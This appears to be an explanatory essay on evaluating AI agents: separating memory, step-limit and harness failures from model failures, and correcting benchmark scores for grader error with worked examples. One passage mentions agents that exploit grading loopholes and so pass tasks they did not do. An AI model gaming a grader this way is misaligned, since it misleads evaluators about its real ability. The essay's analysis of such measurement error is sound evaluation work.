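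An agent's memory can fail when it stores, retrieves or uses information. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) separates these failures by first giving the agent perfect retrieval from its own notes, then supplying the right information directly. If perfect retrieval fixes the problem, that points to the agent's search. If only supplying the information fixes it, that suggests the agent never wrote the information down. If neither helps, the agent probably cannot use what it remembers. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) cites an example of this last failure, a test in which agents scored at most 52.7% even when they received the users' preferences directly.

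Canale and Soulis set aside 31 runs because they ran out of steps. In 26 of them, the model had already completed the task but had not declared it finished, so a higher step limit would have been the wrong remedy. Researchers can find such cases without rerunning anything. *SCOPER* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical surroundings, counts the failed runs in which every goal was met at some step. This count is an upper bound on how many more runs could succeed if the agent always stopped at the right time.

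Whether a run delivers an answer also explains many of the score differences between harnesses. Wang and colleagues compared harnesses on clinical calculation and retrieving patient records. In eight of ten comparisons, scores differed by 2 to 6 points on questions that every harness had answered. The share of runs that produced any answer differed by up to 54 points.

The same help can affect models differently. When Wang and colleagues removed a planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B's typical browser run shrank from about 176 turns to 63, and its score fell from 18% to almost zero. Qwen's score did not change. The tool reminded the agent of unfinished steps, so it may have helped GPT-OSS mainly by keeping it working. Giving an agent a complete plan, as in the running-total task, is a more direct test of whether it can carry out the steps.

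Shortening a task often also gives the agent a clean start. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents repaired 58.9% of bugs when each repair began from a correct repository, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. The bugs were the same, so much of the difficulty came from damage done by their earlier work.

Recovery on one task doesn't establish a general weakness. To test for one, Huang and colleagues built new tasks with the same suspected trigger. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a new task might ask it to query a database and save the result. They tested each of 94 explanations on at least three such tasks. The error never recurred for 48 of the explanations, and it recurred in at least two-thirds of the tasks for only 20. If the error doesn't recur, the explanation may still be right about the original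 run, but it is poor evidence of a general tendency, such as forgetting to save reports.

### Correcting a score of 60%

Suppose an agent passes 120 of 200 tasks, a score of 60%. A reviewer checks the 80 failures and finds 9 false failures and 4 broken tasks, roughly the rates in the audit by Dong and colleagues. Removing the broken tasks leaves 196. The agent completed 129 of these, including the 9 false failures, so its corrected score is 129/196, or 65.8%.

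If a check of the passes then finds that 6 are false, the score falls to 123/196, or 62.8%. Auditing only the failures would have left the score three points too high.

| | Graded as pass | Graded as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the task | 114 | 9 | 123 |
| Did not do the task | 6 | 67 | 73 |
| Total | 120 | 76 | 196 |

The 67 genuine failures in the table still need an explanation, as do the 6 that the grader had passed.

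Checking every run by hand is often too expensive. One can instead estimate the grader's error rates from a sample and correct the score. Let p be the true success rate, a the chance that a true failure passes, and b the chance that a true success fails. The observed pass rate q combines true successes that pass with true failures that pass:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Solving for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

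Here q is 120/196, or 61.2%, a is 6/73, or 8.2%, and b is 9/123, or 7.3%. The formula returns 62.8%, as it should.

The rate b is easy to confuse with the share of failure verdicts that are wrong, because both count the same 9 runs. But b is 9 divided by the 123 true successes, while the share is 9 divided by the 76 failure verdicts, or 11.8%. Using 11.8% as b would raise the corrected score to 66.3%. An audit of failures alone isn't enough to calculate b, because it doesn't show how many of the passes were true successes.

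The share of failure verdicts that are wrong also depends on how often the agent succeeds. With the same grader, fewer than 1% would be wrong for an agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time, but about 60% for one that succeeds 95% of the time. The stronger agent has many successes for the grader to wrongly reject and few real failures.

This distinction can determine whether a correction raises or lowers a score. The correction that Zhu and colleagues worked through for BIRD lowered the top score because it effectively treated 11.65% as the share of wrong verdicts among both passes and failures. If a and b were both 11.65% instead, the formula above would raise that score from 74.9% to 82.5%.

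Rogan and Gladen published the formula for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. In the paper's example, the grader passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, so an observed score of 30% corresponds to a true score of zero. Even with unlimited test answers, an evaluator would need about 200 hand-labelled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points.

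A weak grader makes the estimate less certain, because the formula divides by 1 − a − b. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of this quantity, and that epidemiologists have long warned against using the formula indiscriminately. For agents, the main danger is probably that the grader's error rates differ from one agent to another. An agent that exploits loopholes has a higher a than one that doesn't, so the two need separate samples. The formula also can't identify which runs were graded wrongly, so it doesn't replace reading them.

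### Reasoning or design

Suppose that restoring the agent's memory fixes 30 of the 67 genuine failures, and that using a stronger model in the original harness fixes 40. These add up to 70, so at least three failures can be fixed by either change. Those failures can be attributed to the harness, because better memory would have prevented them, or to the model, because a stronger one would have succeeded. Both explanations are correct, so the failures can't always be divided into "reasoning" and "design" with shares that add up to 100%.

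Success with help also doesn't show that the original test was faulty. If an agent books correctly after receiving a list of permitted flights, that shows it can do the task with the list. A test of whether the agent can apply the airline's policy should still withhold the list. The test would be faulty if it withheld the policy too, because then even a highly skilled agent couldn't work out which flights are permitted.

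Lost memory is hard to classify as either a limit of reasoning or a flaw in the test. An agent can fail because its harness deleted an earlier conclusion, even if the task is possible, the grade is correct and each decision is sensible given what the model could see. This is a defect in how the agent was built, but it becomes a flaw in the test if the harness came with the benchmark and the score is presented as the model's ability.

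Most such failures can reasonably be counted against the model. Work often involves missing notes and awkward tools, and a capable worker writes things down and checks whether a list is complete. Better models also cope better with the same obstacles, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness.

The opposing case is that a model can reason only about its input. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that a model keeps nothing between steps except what the harness puts back into that input. Few people would play a game well if they forgot their reasoning after every move. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against concluding that models lack an ability because they miss standards that humans would miss too. Blaming the model can also lead engineers to retrain it when changing a setting would be enough.

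The evidence needed depends on the claim. Showing that a model cannot do a task requires testing it in several reasonable harnesses, because one bad harness could explain the failure. Showing that an agent is not ready for customers requires testing only the harness they will get along with the model. Zhang and colleagues accept that separating model from harness is artificial when describing a deployed agent, but argue that a comparison between models has to isolate the model's contribution. That seems right, so the same failed run can count against the agent without counting against the model.

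The harness's share of the variation in scores also isn't fixed. It depends on which models and harnesses are compared. On 100 software repairs, Zhang and colleagues found that the variance in scores between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. Wang and colleagues attributed 58% of the variance in their medical tests to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to how well the two suited each other and 18% to chance. Zhang and colleagues had chosen three models with similar coding scores and built one harness without retries or any way to compress the history, while Wang and colleagues used a wider range of models and five existing harnesses.

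The line between model failures and harness failures can also move as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that elaborate coding harnesses generally add less to stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.3 in one such harness and 33.7 in a minimal one, although some earlier DeepSeek models had gained more from the elaborate harness. Those models may have needed it for work that the newer one can do itself. Other kinds of help can still make a large difference to a strong model, as the provider adapter did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.
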